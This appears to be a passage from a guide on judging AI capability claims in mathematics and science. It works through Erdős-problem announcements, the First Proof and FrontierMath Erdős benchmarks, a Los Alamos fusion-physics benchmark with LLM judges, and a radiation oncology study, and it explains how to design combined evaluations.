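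| Model A is better than model B | Both models' answers to the same questions, compared in pairs; about 1,000 questions for a gap of 3 points | Interval for the difference, and the number of models compared |
| The model cannot do this | Many failures with varied prompts, good tools and enough time | Highest success rate that the failures still allow, and the conditions tested |
| The model is good at this field of science | Several kinds of test that cover the field, with sound answer keys and varied wording | Separate scores for each kind of task, with their intervals |

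## Checking a striking success or failure

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that mathematicians had published long before. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, had listed the problems as open on his Erdős Problems website because he did not know of these papers. The executive withdrew the claim after Bloom objected.

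Finding ten forgotten solutions was useful, and OpenAI could fairly have presented it as a successful literature search. But the claim that the solutions were new mathematics failed a simple check. The table lists seven checks that can expose misleading successes and failures.

| Check | Why a success may mislead | Why a failure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result right? | It has a hidden error or answers an easier question | The answer key, grader or software is faulty |
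| Was it new? | Someone had already published the answer | The open problem has no solution of the kind the test accepts |
| How many attempts were there? | Nobody reported the failures | The model had one try at something it can do half the time |
| Who chose the problem? | Someone who expected the model to solve it | Someone who kept only problems that models had failed |
| What did humans add? | A hint or the key idea | Less time or fewer tools than a real user would allow |
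| Does it hold on nearby problems? | The problem happened to resemble a known one | The wording happened to confuse the model |
| Which model was it, and when? | Few people can use that model | Better models have replaced it |

### Correct answers to old questions

Bubeck and colleagues explain that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. A correct proof of an "open" problem may therefore repeat a known result. Their collection's section "Clique-avoiding codes: a cautionary tale" describes a combinatorics question for which GPT-5 produced a proof. The researchers took the proof to be new and later found that it had already been published.

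*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases from the team's run of the Aletheia agent on 700 Erdős problems. Aletheia settled problem 397 with a simple counterexample, which GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, later found too. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, apparently without the paper's authors realizing it. Social media users credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333 until Feng's team pointed out that the literature already contained a solution.

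Feng and colleagues spent more effort finding out whether Aletheia's solutions were new, and whether they addressed the intended problem, than checking the mathematics. A search for a problem's name will miss an answer that appears as a special case of a broader theorem. A model may also have learned the answer in training and reproduce it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's logs to confirm that it hadn't copied the solutions it seemed to have rediscovered, but logs can't show what a model learned in training.

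Formal checking doesn't solve this problem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can verify every step. It can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or that it is the one Erdős had in mind. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated on Bloom's site, which had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then found that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

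Even careful lists of open problems can contain solved ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one after a second review found the answer in the literature. Evaluators can reduce the risk of announcing a known solution as new by first showing it privately to specialists, as Feng's team did. They can also ask a model to search for earlier solutions, since GPT-5 was already good at that in October 2025.

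### Thirteen out of 700

Aletheia's verifier, which checks its answers, rated 212 of the 700 as potentially correct, including the 200 that mathematicians could mark. Of the 13 that answered the question Erdős had intended, five seemed to be new. For another five, Aletheia found a published solution. It worked out the other three itself, but the team then found earlier solutions.

The same study therefore gives several different percentages:

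| What the figure measures | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Listed problems addressed in any way | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
| Listed problems with a seemingly new answer to at least one part | 5 of 700 | 0.7% |
| Listed problems with a seemingly new and complete answer | 2 of 700 | 0.3% |
| Clearly marked candidates that answered the intended question | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include results found in the literature as well as solutions, and a database labelled the 700 problems open, but no one had confirmed that they were. The mathematicians also didn't examine the 488 answers that the verifier had rejected, some of which may have been right. A mathematician deciding whether to read Aletheia's output would learn most from the last row and from how many candidates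 were fundamentally flawed (137 of 200).

Later accounts give different totals, mostly because the search for earlier solutions continued. Feng's team once counted nine new solutions, then cut the number to five after finding more of the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four. Such a drop is to be expected, because Feng's team had described its classification as at best an upper bound on novelty.

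In a separate experiment, one team ran a proof-searching agent on 353 Erdős statements written in Lean, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. These four are unrelated to Aletheia's four. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, also warns against treating its list of claimed solutions as a definitive count.

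Feng's experts thought none of Aletheia's five new results was worth a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. They were most impressed by the solution to problem 1051, about whether a certain infinite sum is irrational. Mathematicians and AI systems later extended that solution into a research paper. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

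That was a fair judgement of those results, but it did not hold for long as a limit on AI. On 20 May 2026, less than four months later, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The problem was famous and had a long record of partial results. Bloom had criticized the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure. He and Adamczewski call the solutions to this problem and two others "a watershed moment".

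### First Proof and its expert referees

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said that most of the evidence about AI and open problems had not come from controlled tests. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also objected that costs, human guidance and overlap with earlier literature were often unclear. To turn a demonstration into a measurement, organizers have to set the problems, attempts, budget and permitted help in advance and report every result.

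First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, moved towards this in stages. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) let anyone try the first batch of ten problems in *First Proof*, and neither checked for human help nor graded the answers. OpenAI at first believed its solution to problem 2 was likely correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

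The second batch was a formal test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026). They collected ten new problems that mathematicians had solved in at most eight pages but had not made public. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each system one attempt and 24 hours, with no human input. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors that an expert could easily fix.

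Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. One system solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Some of the successes relied heavily on earlier work. Three systems solved a problem related to the shape of paper Möbius bands by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a similar question. Several solutions borrowed Schwartz's terms and even his labels without citing the paper.

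The organizers' selection made the test harder than a random sample of short research problems. They had tried the candidates on several leading models, none of which solved any of the final ten. They had also dropped two candidates because the literature almost answered them. The June result is therefore a poor estimate of how often a mathematician would get a correct proof by asking a model to prove an ordinary lemma, and the true rate was probably higher.

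The organizers tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026, this time allowing proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved every problem, leaving aside faults in citation and writing. The table gives the scores, with the base models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). All the systems except GPT-6 Astra itself are harnesses, software that calls a model many times, splits up the work and checks it.

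| System | Models it used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, by First Proof's count. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' paper, gives June scores of six and four out of nine because it leaves out a problem on which the system failed for technical reasons. The October problems were different, and ten problems are too few to measure such an improvement precisely. A score of seven out of ten has an exact 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%.

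The low scores in the table also need checking. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so its score does not measure what the model can do. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Declining made sense because the organizers gave negative marks to discourage wrong answers. Three of the five solutions Siege submitted were correct. Every solution from Humanize had major errors, so a mathematician would have had much more trouble using it than Siege, although their scores differed by only three points.

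GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, while ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, so a correct answer in this test may still need considerable work before publication.

### FrontierMath Erdős and its fixed budget

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom used problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, so no model could have learned a solution in training. Bloom selected 65 problems from the 652 open ones on the site, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark states them as 68 conjectures in Lean, of which 50 came from an existing public library and 18 were prepared by Adamczewski and Bloom. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with no human help, a 72-hour limit and a $300 budget.

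A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite networks and proved one about the prime factors of sums. The two results cost $218 and $247. Two successes in 68 attempts give an exact confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% for the success rate, while none in 68 is consistent with a rate of up to 5%. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra would do better than the others on a wider pool of such problems.

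The repeated attempts are more convincing. Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures again, less systematically and often with bigger budgets. It disproved the network conjecture in all six attempts and proved the prime-factor conjecture in all four, so neither result was a fluke. It also resolved three others in at least one attempt, bringing the total to five. One was Erdős problem 1, a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures.

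Reporting "five of 68" as the benchmark score would be wrong because the other models did not get those extra attempts. The five results cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run. Even the score of two depends on how the testers calculated costs. They had initially priced GPT-6 Astra at about half its eventual price, so some attempts cost more than $500. They recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405.

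The 3% on this test isn't comparable with First Proof's 70% for the same model. Mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems, often in days or weeks, whereas many of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures had been open for decades. First Proof also uses referees, who read ordinary mathematical writing and can forgive a small slip, while FrontierMath Erdős requires a complete formal proof in Lean. A model that finds the right argument still fails if it can't build the necessary background theory in Lean, so a low score may understate its mathematical ability.

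### When a failure is out of date

*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported the results of First Proof's second batch in *Scientific American* in June. *Nature* wrote that the models "didn't live up to" the skills of top mathematicians. Both described a test of ten problems. Four months later, the best system solved nine out of ten new problems, so it would have been wrong by then to quote the June grade as AI's current level.

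Research papers go out of date in the same way, and many test models that are already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields including medicine, law and scientific reasoning. Where possible, they used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the models in each paper with the best publicly available model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by about four points a year.

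The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the other dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may inflate the overall figure, or researchers who record dates may also tend to use newer models. Either way, the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best one available.

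Vague reporting makes the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether the reasoning mode was on. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" can't tell whether the study used a small, cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

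None of this shows that the papers' findings are false. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and a newer model might fail the same test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point after auditing 40 hand-picked publications, in which the newest model was typically about nine months old at publication. An old study can still be a sound record of what its models did. The reader should cite the result with its model and date, and rerun a few of the tasks on a current model before saying that AI can't do them.

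Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show whether people are generally too impressed by AI or not impressed enough. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd also underestimated progress, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

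Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That rule fits a period of unusually fast progress and may not hold in the next. Still, the record is a good reason to check a reported failure as carefully as a reported success.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, a reasonable doubt can quickly become outdated. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 more problems.

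In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) apply several of the checks in the table to this October release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and prove special cases of another 27%, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a 45% success rate. None of these rates applies to open problems in general, because they all depend on which problems OpenAI chose.

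The release includes a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only ten of the results came with their prompts, so outsiders can't fully check what humans contributed to the rest.

After Lean accepts a proof, a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem. One paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a specialist can check it quickly. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.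 That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to check those too.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns the exact location of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

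This count is strong evidence because a fixed rule, not an AI company, determined the problems on the list. It is also evidence against the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by finding odd counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The count doesn't give a success rate per attempt, because it omits failed AI attempts at the other 68.

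### From proofs to laboratories

Language models' results in mathematics make it hard to argue that they can only repeat what they have read. Those results are weaker evidence about laboratory science, mainly because answers there take much longer to check. At GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate on FrontierMath Erdős, each solution cost about $10,000. If a biologist's ideas worked at the same rate and each took a month to test, they would need nearly three years of laboratory work, on average, to find one that worked.

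Laboratory results also depend on facts that reasoning can't supply, such as how a particular batch of cells will behave. Experiments need replication, unlike correct proofs, because an experiment can succeed once as a result of a contaminated sample. Sehwag and colleagues found that models correctly predicted the outcomes of real experiments only 14% to 26% of the time. Those models are now old, and neither that result nor the "C–" in mathematics should be treated as a permanent limit. But proofs of famous theorems don't show that newer models would be much better at predicting experiments.

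The success in mathematics should carry over most directly to the parts of science that resemble it, such as deriving an equation, finding an error in a theory or writing a simulation that others can test. Even there, the benefits may take time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical.

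The evidence also doesn't show whether models can choose what to study. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős both give models the questions, and First Proof's organizers say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions. A laboratory scientist has to decide which question is worth months of work, and then whether a surprising result is a discovery or a fault in the equipment.

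Laboratories could run their own version of First Proof. Several labs would each register an unsolved practical question, such as how to make a certain cell type survive freezing. Models and specialists would propose the same number of experiments within a fixed budget, and technicians would carry them out without knowing which proposals came from models. The labs would publish every result, including failures, and repeat the apparent successes in a second lab. This would take months and cost far more than checking ten proofs, but it would directly measure whether models choose better experiments than specialists do.

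## Using both methods on the same models: a fusion-physics example

The fusion benchmark from Los Alamos was part of an October 2026 study that also used expert cases. Radha and colleagues, from the laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA, scored 22 models on the 250 questions. They then examined how the leading models handled one problem about a growing ripple, and gave a newer model a much longer research task. The scores measure how often the models went wrong in fusion physics, and the cases show some of the ways they did.

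### Scoring 16,500 answers

Two fusion researchers independently reviewed each question and its reference answer. When the reviewers disagreed, the team reworded the question or added context, while trying not to give the answer away. The final set has 73 qualitative questions, 64 numerical calculations, 60 symbolic derivations, 52 requests for an equation and one multiple-choice question.

Each model had three attempts at every question. Empty answers, refusals and answers that broke off partway scored zero. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra) graded the rest without knowing which model had written them, and the team took the median of their scores.

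An answer to a numerical question can earn up to 55 points for its value, 15 for units, 20 for method, and 10 for assumptions and uncertainty. If at least two judges find a critical error, such as a wrong equation or unit, the answer can't score more than 40, even if its final number is right. An answer with a correct value but an invalid or contradictory derivation can't score more than 70. The table applies these rules to four invented answers.

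| Answer | Value | Units | Method | Assumptions | Total | After the caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 55 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Right value, contradictory derivation | 55 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Right value by luck, critical physics error | 55 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Sound method, wrong value that judges call critical | 0 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 40 |

A program that checked only the final number would accept the second and third answers. The caps prevent that, but they also give the third and fourth answers the same score, even though a physicist could fix the fourth in a minute and would have to discard the third.

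### What the scores show

Claude Sonnet 5, the overall leader, also led in eight of the ten topics. The table gives the scores of the top four models.

| Model | Overall | Qualitative | Equations | Symbolic | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 58.9 |
| Inkling Small | 65.9 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 74.6 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 55.3 |
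| Nemotron Ultra | 58.3 | 59.2 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 48.5 |

Below these four, the confidence intervals overlap too much for a stable ranking. Some models further down did much better on some kinds of task than on others. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, scored 70.1 on symbolic derivations but 34.1 on qualitative reasoning.

It would be easy to read Claude Sonnet 5's 58.9 on numerical questions as "right about 59% of the time", which is far too generous. The judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model. Because such an answer can score at most 40, a model that makes critical errors in a share r of its answers can't average more than

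40r + 100(1 − r)

An average of 58.9 is possible only if r is 0.685 or less. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore made critical errors in between 58% and 69% of its numerical answers. At most 42% were free of them, and partial credit accounts for the rest of its score. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's calculations needs the critical error rate more than the average score, so evaluators who use a rubric like this one should publish both for every model.

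The team also made its own fusion model, Prospero, by training a smaller open model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on about a million questions with worked answers. Its overall score rose by 10.7 points, to about 40. Most of the gain came from qualitative questions, where its score rose from 32.3 to 51.7. Its score on numerical questions rose only from 18.8 to 23.2.

Prospero did better than the original model on 169 questions, the same on 28 and worse on 53. One of the 53 asked for the speed of a shell that accelerates by blowing material off its outer surface. The answer is the rocket equation

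u = uₑₓ ln(M₀/M)

where uₑₓ is the exhaust speed, M₀ the starting mass and M the mass that remains. The original model got this right in two of its three attempts. Prospero counted the momentum of the lost material twice and lost the logarithm every time. The rocket equation is basic to this kind of fusion, and nobody could have guessed from a ten-point gain that extra training in the subject had damaged the model's grasp of it.

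Another experiment tested whether the models lacked information by giving them a research tool that supplied relevant literature. The score of Gemma 4, a small model, rose from 34.7 to between 48 and 50. GPT-5.4 improved little, from 63.2 to at most 64.5, which could be chance.

### A ripple between two fluids

When a light fluid pushes a heavy one, any ripple on the boundary between them grows. This is the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, and in a fusion capsule it can spoil the compression of the fuel. Radha and colleagues asked the models about a ripple with a starting height η₀ of 1 micrometre (µm) and a wavelength λ of 100 µm, under an acceleration g of 8.2 × 10¹⁵ cm/s². The Atwood number A, which measures the density contrast, was 0.5, so the heavy fluid was three times as dense as the light one. The models had to give the ripple's height after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds.

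While the ripple is small, it grows at the rate

γ = √(Agk), with k = 2π/λ

With lengths in centimetres, k is 628 and γ is √(0.5 × 8.2 × 10¹⁵ × 628), or about 1.6 × 10⁹ per second. That is 1.6 per nanosecond. If the boundary starts at rest, the height at time t is

η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt)

where cosh(γt) is the average of e^(γt) and e^(−γt). The formula gives 2.6 µm at 1 nanosecond and 100 µm at 3.3 nanoseconds.

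The second figure is suspect because the formula holds only while the ripple's height is much smaller than its wavelength, and by then the two would be equal. In reality, growth settles to a roughly constant speed well before that. In the team's simplest treatment, this happens when the height reaches a tenth of the wavelength, or 10 µm, at about 1.86 nanoseconds. The ripple is then growing by 16 µm per nanosecond, so it gains another 23 µm in the remaining 1.44 nanoseconds and reaches a final height of about 33 µm. Linear theory therefore overestimates the final height by a factor of three.

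None of the top four models got the later height right. Claude Sonnet 5 used the cosh formula at both times but warned that the ripple would no longer follow it. Inkling Small gave a similar warning and explained two possible choices for the starting motion. Nemotron Ultra and GPT-5.4 gave no warning. Nemotron Ultra used the cosh formula, while GPT-5.4 used a pure exponential, η₀e^(γt), which assumes that the ripple is already growing at the start and gives about 5 µm and 200 µm. Some of the other models made the same mistake about the later time, and others mixed up their units.

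Hydrodynamics was Claude Sonnet 5's second-weakest topic in the benchmark, at 58.3, but that score doesn't distinguish a model that can't do the algebra from one that does it well and applies it where it no longer holds. The case study showed that the leading models knew the theory needed for the ripple problem but had trouble with its limits. The benchmark's rubric would also have hidden the most useful difference among the four models. It gives an answer with a critical error at most 40, whether or not the answer includes a warning. But a physicist who read Claude Sonnet 5's warning would know not to use the 100 µm figure, while one who read Nemotron Ultra's answer might put it into a design.

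### Telling the model more

Radha and colleagues then tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model. With extra documents, it discussed the end of linear growth better than the earlier models had, but still didn't reach the answer. With tools, more thinking time and follow-up questions, it worked backwards to the team's solution. Finally, the team rewrote the prompt. They told GPT-5.6 Sol that growth changes from a hyperbolic cosine to a straight line in time, and asked it to develop a simple model of where the change happens. It then got the right result.

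The new prompt gave away a crucial step, as Lupsasca's flat-space warm-up had for the black-hole equation, so GPT-5.6 Sol solved an easier problem than the one the others had failed. The team also changed the model and the prompt together. They could have separated the two effects by trying both prompts several times on both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.4 had also solved the rewritten version, the earlier failure would have come from not noticing that the formula had stopped working.

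The original prompt has a fault of its own, because it doesn't say which treatment of the slower growth to use. The choice makes a considerable difference:

| Treatment | Height at 3.3 nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| Growth slows at a tenth of the wavelength | 33 µm |
| Growth slows when it reaches the known final speed of a rising bubble | 34 µm |
| Growth slows when kη = 1, at about 16 µm | 45 µm |
| Cosh formula throughout | 100 µm |
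| Exponential throughout | 200 µm |

The team used the first two treatments. The third is also defensible, since they describe nonlinear effects as important when kη is around 1, but a grader who insisted on 33 µm would mark it wrong. The models' answers of 100 and 200 µm are too high under any of these treatments, so the vague prompt doesn't excuse them. Still, a fairer test would accept a range from about 30 to 50 µm and give separate credit for noticing that growth must slow.

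### A longer problem with references and tools

In the second case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out when a plasma of hydrogen and boron could keep itself burning. This fuel is attractive because its main reaction releases no neutrons, but it is very hard to ignite. The model received three references and could run Python. Its task was to derive the ignition conditions, program them, check its work and identify which assumptions mattered most. Fusion scientists read the resulting document closely.

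Ignition requires the heat that fusion products leave in the plasma to exceed the losses from radiation and conduction. One question is how much boron to use. If boron makes up a fraction x of the nuclei, fusion power is proportional to x(1 − x). Boron has five times the charge of hydrogen, so radiation losses are proportional to (1 + 4x)(1 + 24x). The ratio of the two is greatest when

124x² + 2x − 1 = 0

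which gives x = 0.082, the value GPT-5.6 Sol derived. The model also converted the energies in one reference to the frame of reference that the calculation needed, although nobody had told it to. Its reaction rates differed from a published graph by at most 2.44%, by its own reading of the graph.

In this case, GPT-5.6 Sol did identify where its formulas stopped working. It wrote that the electrons would move at close to the speed of light, which the supplied radiation formula doesn't account for, and added a rough correction. It also wrote that a full calculation would have to include collisions between electrons and nuclei. That warning matters a great deal for its most favorable result, in which the electrons were at a tenth of the temperature of the nuclei and the plasma needed an areal density (density times radius) of only 4.8 g/cm². When the temperatures were equal and the plasma reabsorbed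 nearly half of its radiation, it needed 82 g/cm². Collisions, which the calculation left out, would heat the cool electrons, so a reader who took the 4.8 g/cm² figure without the warning would badly underestimate the difficulty.

The prompt for the boron problem asked GPT-5.6 Sol to justify its approximations and to investigate any disagreement between the derivation and the program. The ripple prompt did not, so the boron result doesn't show that the model had overcome the weakness that the ripple problem exposed. Radha and colleagues also describe only one result and don't say how many attempts came before it. The case therefore shows that a model with tools can carry out a study like this under expert review, but not how often.

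### How far to trust the judges

Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also contestants, and finished third and fourth. A model may prefer answers written in its own style even when it doesn't know who wrote them. Taking the median limits how much any one judge can change a score. On one attempt at the ripple problem, Mistral Medium 3.5 gave 100 points and the other two judges gave 40 because of the physics error, so the answer scored 40. All three judges also ranked the same top three models in the same order, so favouritism didn't decide the winner. It could still have added a few points to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, which the team could measure by rescoring each model without its own verdicts.

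The experts checked the judges on only ten questions, one chosen at random from each of the ten topics. They reviewed all three judges' verdicts on each question and agreed with all 30. If the judges were wrong on a quarter of the questions, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors about 6% of the time.

The perfect agreement is also a little odd. Any two judges agreed about critical errors in only 82% to 88% of answers, so the three judges must have split on more than a fifth of them. Nobody can agree with all three judges when they disagree with each other, and the chance of drawing ten answers without a split is below 10%. Either the team happened to draw clear cases or it checked something looser than the exact verdicts. The ranking of the top models is probably sound, since it hardly depends on the judge, but the error rates need a larger check by experts who grade the answers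 before seeing the judges' verdicts.

The results are also a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, according to its *System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the cases, scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, behind GPT-6 Astra at 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places. But a high score doesn't establish how well a model will do on a real task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four other models on work from the organization that compiles the index, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

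### Exam questions and real patients

Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used both methods in medicine in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*. They gave GPT-5 a 300-question exam for trainee cancer specialists and then 60 cases drawn from real patients. Human specialists graded its responses to the cases, so the study did not rely on LLM judges as the fusion team did.

GPT-5 averaged 92.8% on the exam over five runs, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4 in earlier work. It correctly answered 47 of the 49 questions about choosing a treatment. Four senior radiation oncologists also rated its proposed treatments for 60 cases from 1 (not clinically justifiable) to 4 (fully correct). The average was 3.24, but 19 cases averaged below 3. The five lowest-rated proposals contained major errors, three in the radiotherapy and two in the drug treatment. A hospital that had looked only at the exam's treatment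 questions would have expected far fewer problems.

The cases also showed the kinds of mistakes to expect. GPT-5 recommended an extra dose of radiation that guidelines don't support, and it left out a genetic marker that matters for planning treatment of rectal cancer. For several patients it proposed a bone drug on a schedule that doctors use for osteoporosis, not cancer.

But the specialists hardly agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.083 for correctness and slightly below zero for completeness and for hallucinations (invented or unsupported content). They flagged hallucinations in 24 of their 240 ratings, but no two of them ever flagged the same case. This is because they could classify the same error differently, as with the osteoporosis schedule, which three specialists called incorrect and the fourth called a hallucination. Dinç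 and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the variety of acceptable treatments. The grading format may also have contributed, since the specialists rated a two-line summary of each plan, which could omit details from the full plan. The average of 3.24 is therefore rough, and the list of errors is more useful.

### Planning a combined evaluation

An evaluator can use the strengths of both studies by starting with cases. Experts give two or three current models a few problems from their own work, have each model try each problem several times, and read every answer. They look for types of failure that they can define clearly enough for someone else to recognize. A good example from the ripple problem is using a familiar formula outside the range where it is valid without saying so. The definition should distinguish a model that gives a warning from one that doesn't.

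The next step is to measure how often each type of failure happens, using questions written for the purpose. To test for the failure in the ripple problem, about half the questions should use a formula that breaks down and half should use one that holds, to catch a model that attaches a warning to everything. The questions should also cover many parts of physics, with examples such as pendulums on wide swings and gases under high pressure. If a model fails 15 of 30 questions, its true failure rate could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. If it fails 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%.

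A language model can draft these questions, but experts need to check them. Los Alamos scientists reviewed a sample of 650 machine-written questions for Prospero's training, rewrote many of them and kept only 450. (Gibson (2026), in *When AI meets fusion*, the laboratory's own account, puts the starting number at 600.)

LLM judges from companies with no model in the test can then grade the answers, with the usual blind check by experts on a random sample of passes and failures. The evaluator can use that sample to correct the result. Suppose the judges pass 60% of a model's answers, and the experts find that 10% of the passes are wrong and 5% of the failures are right. The corrected success rate is

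0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

or 56%.

The evaluator then tests the models on new cases that nobody used in writing the questions. The first cases can't confirm the results, because the evaluator based the questions on the failures in them. The published ripple problem is also no longer a reliable test, since its solution may be in newer models' training data. Before running the new cases, the evaluator should write down the results they expect based on the measured failure rates. If a model missed a formula's limits on 40% of the questions but misses them in nearly every long problem, the short questions made the limits too easy to spot. A new type of failure would need its own set of questions.

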